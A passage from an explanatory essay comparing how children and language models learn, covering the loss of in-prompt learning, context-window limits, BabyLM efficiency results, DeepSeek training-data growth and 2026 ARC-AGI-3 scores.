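A second difficulty is that the preschooler still knows "ibex" the next day, while a model loses a word it learned from its prompt once the prompt is gone. If learning has to last, examples in a prompt aren't equivalent to a person's few trials. Longer prompts help, but DeepSeek-V4's limit of a million tokens covers only about as many words as a person hears in 25 days, at 30,000 words a day. Software can save notes for later sessions, and further training can put new facts in the weights, though the models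 that worked out the identity of City 50337 needed many documents. Sutskever considers continual learning so important that he imagines a future superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it.

It's also hard to say whether machines are becoming more efficient. In BabyLM's Strict track, no 2025 entry beat the winning design from 2024, though results in the Strict-Small track improved slightly. The tests have since changed, so the 2026 averages aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Measured efficiency can also depend on when researchers stop training, as *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* found for the number of tokens saved. The largest models are also training on more data. In 2024, DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens. It trained V4-Pro on more than twice as many, though V4-Pro can also do more.

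Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which reward using few actions, rose sharply during 2026. Models therefore became much quicker at learning an unfamiliar game within a session, but the scores don't measure how much training this improvement required.
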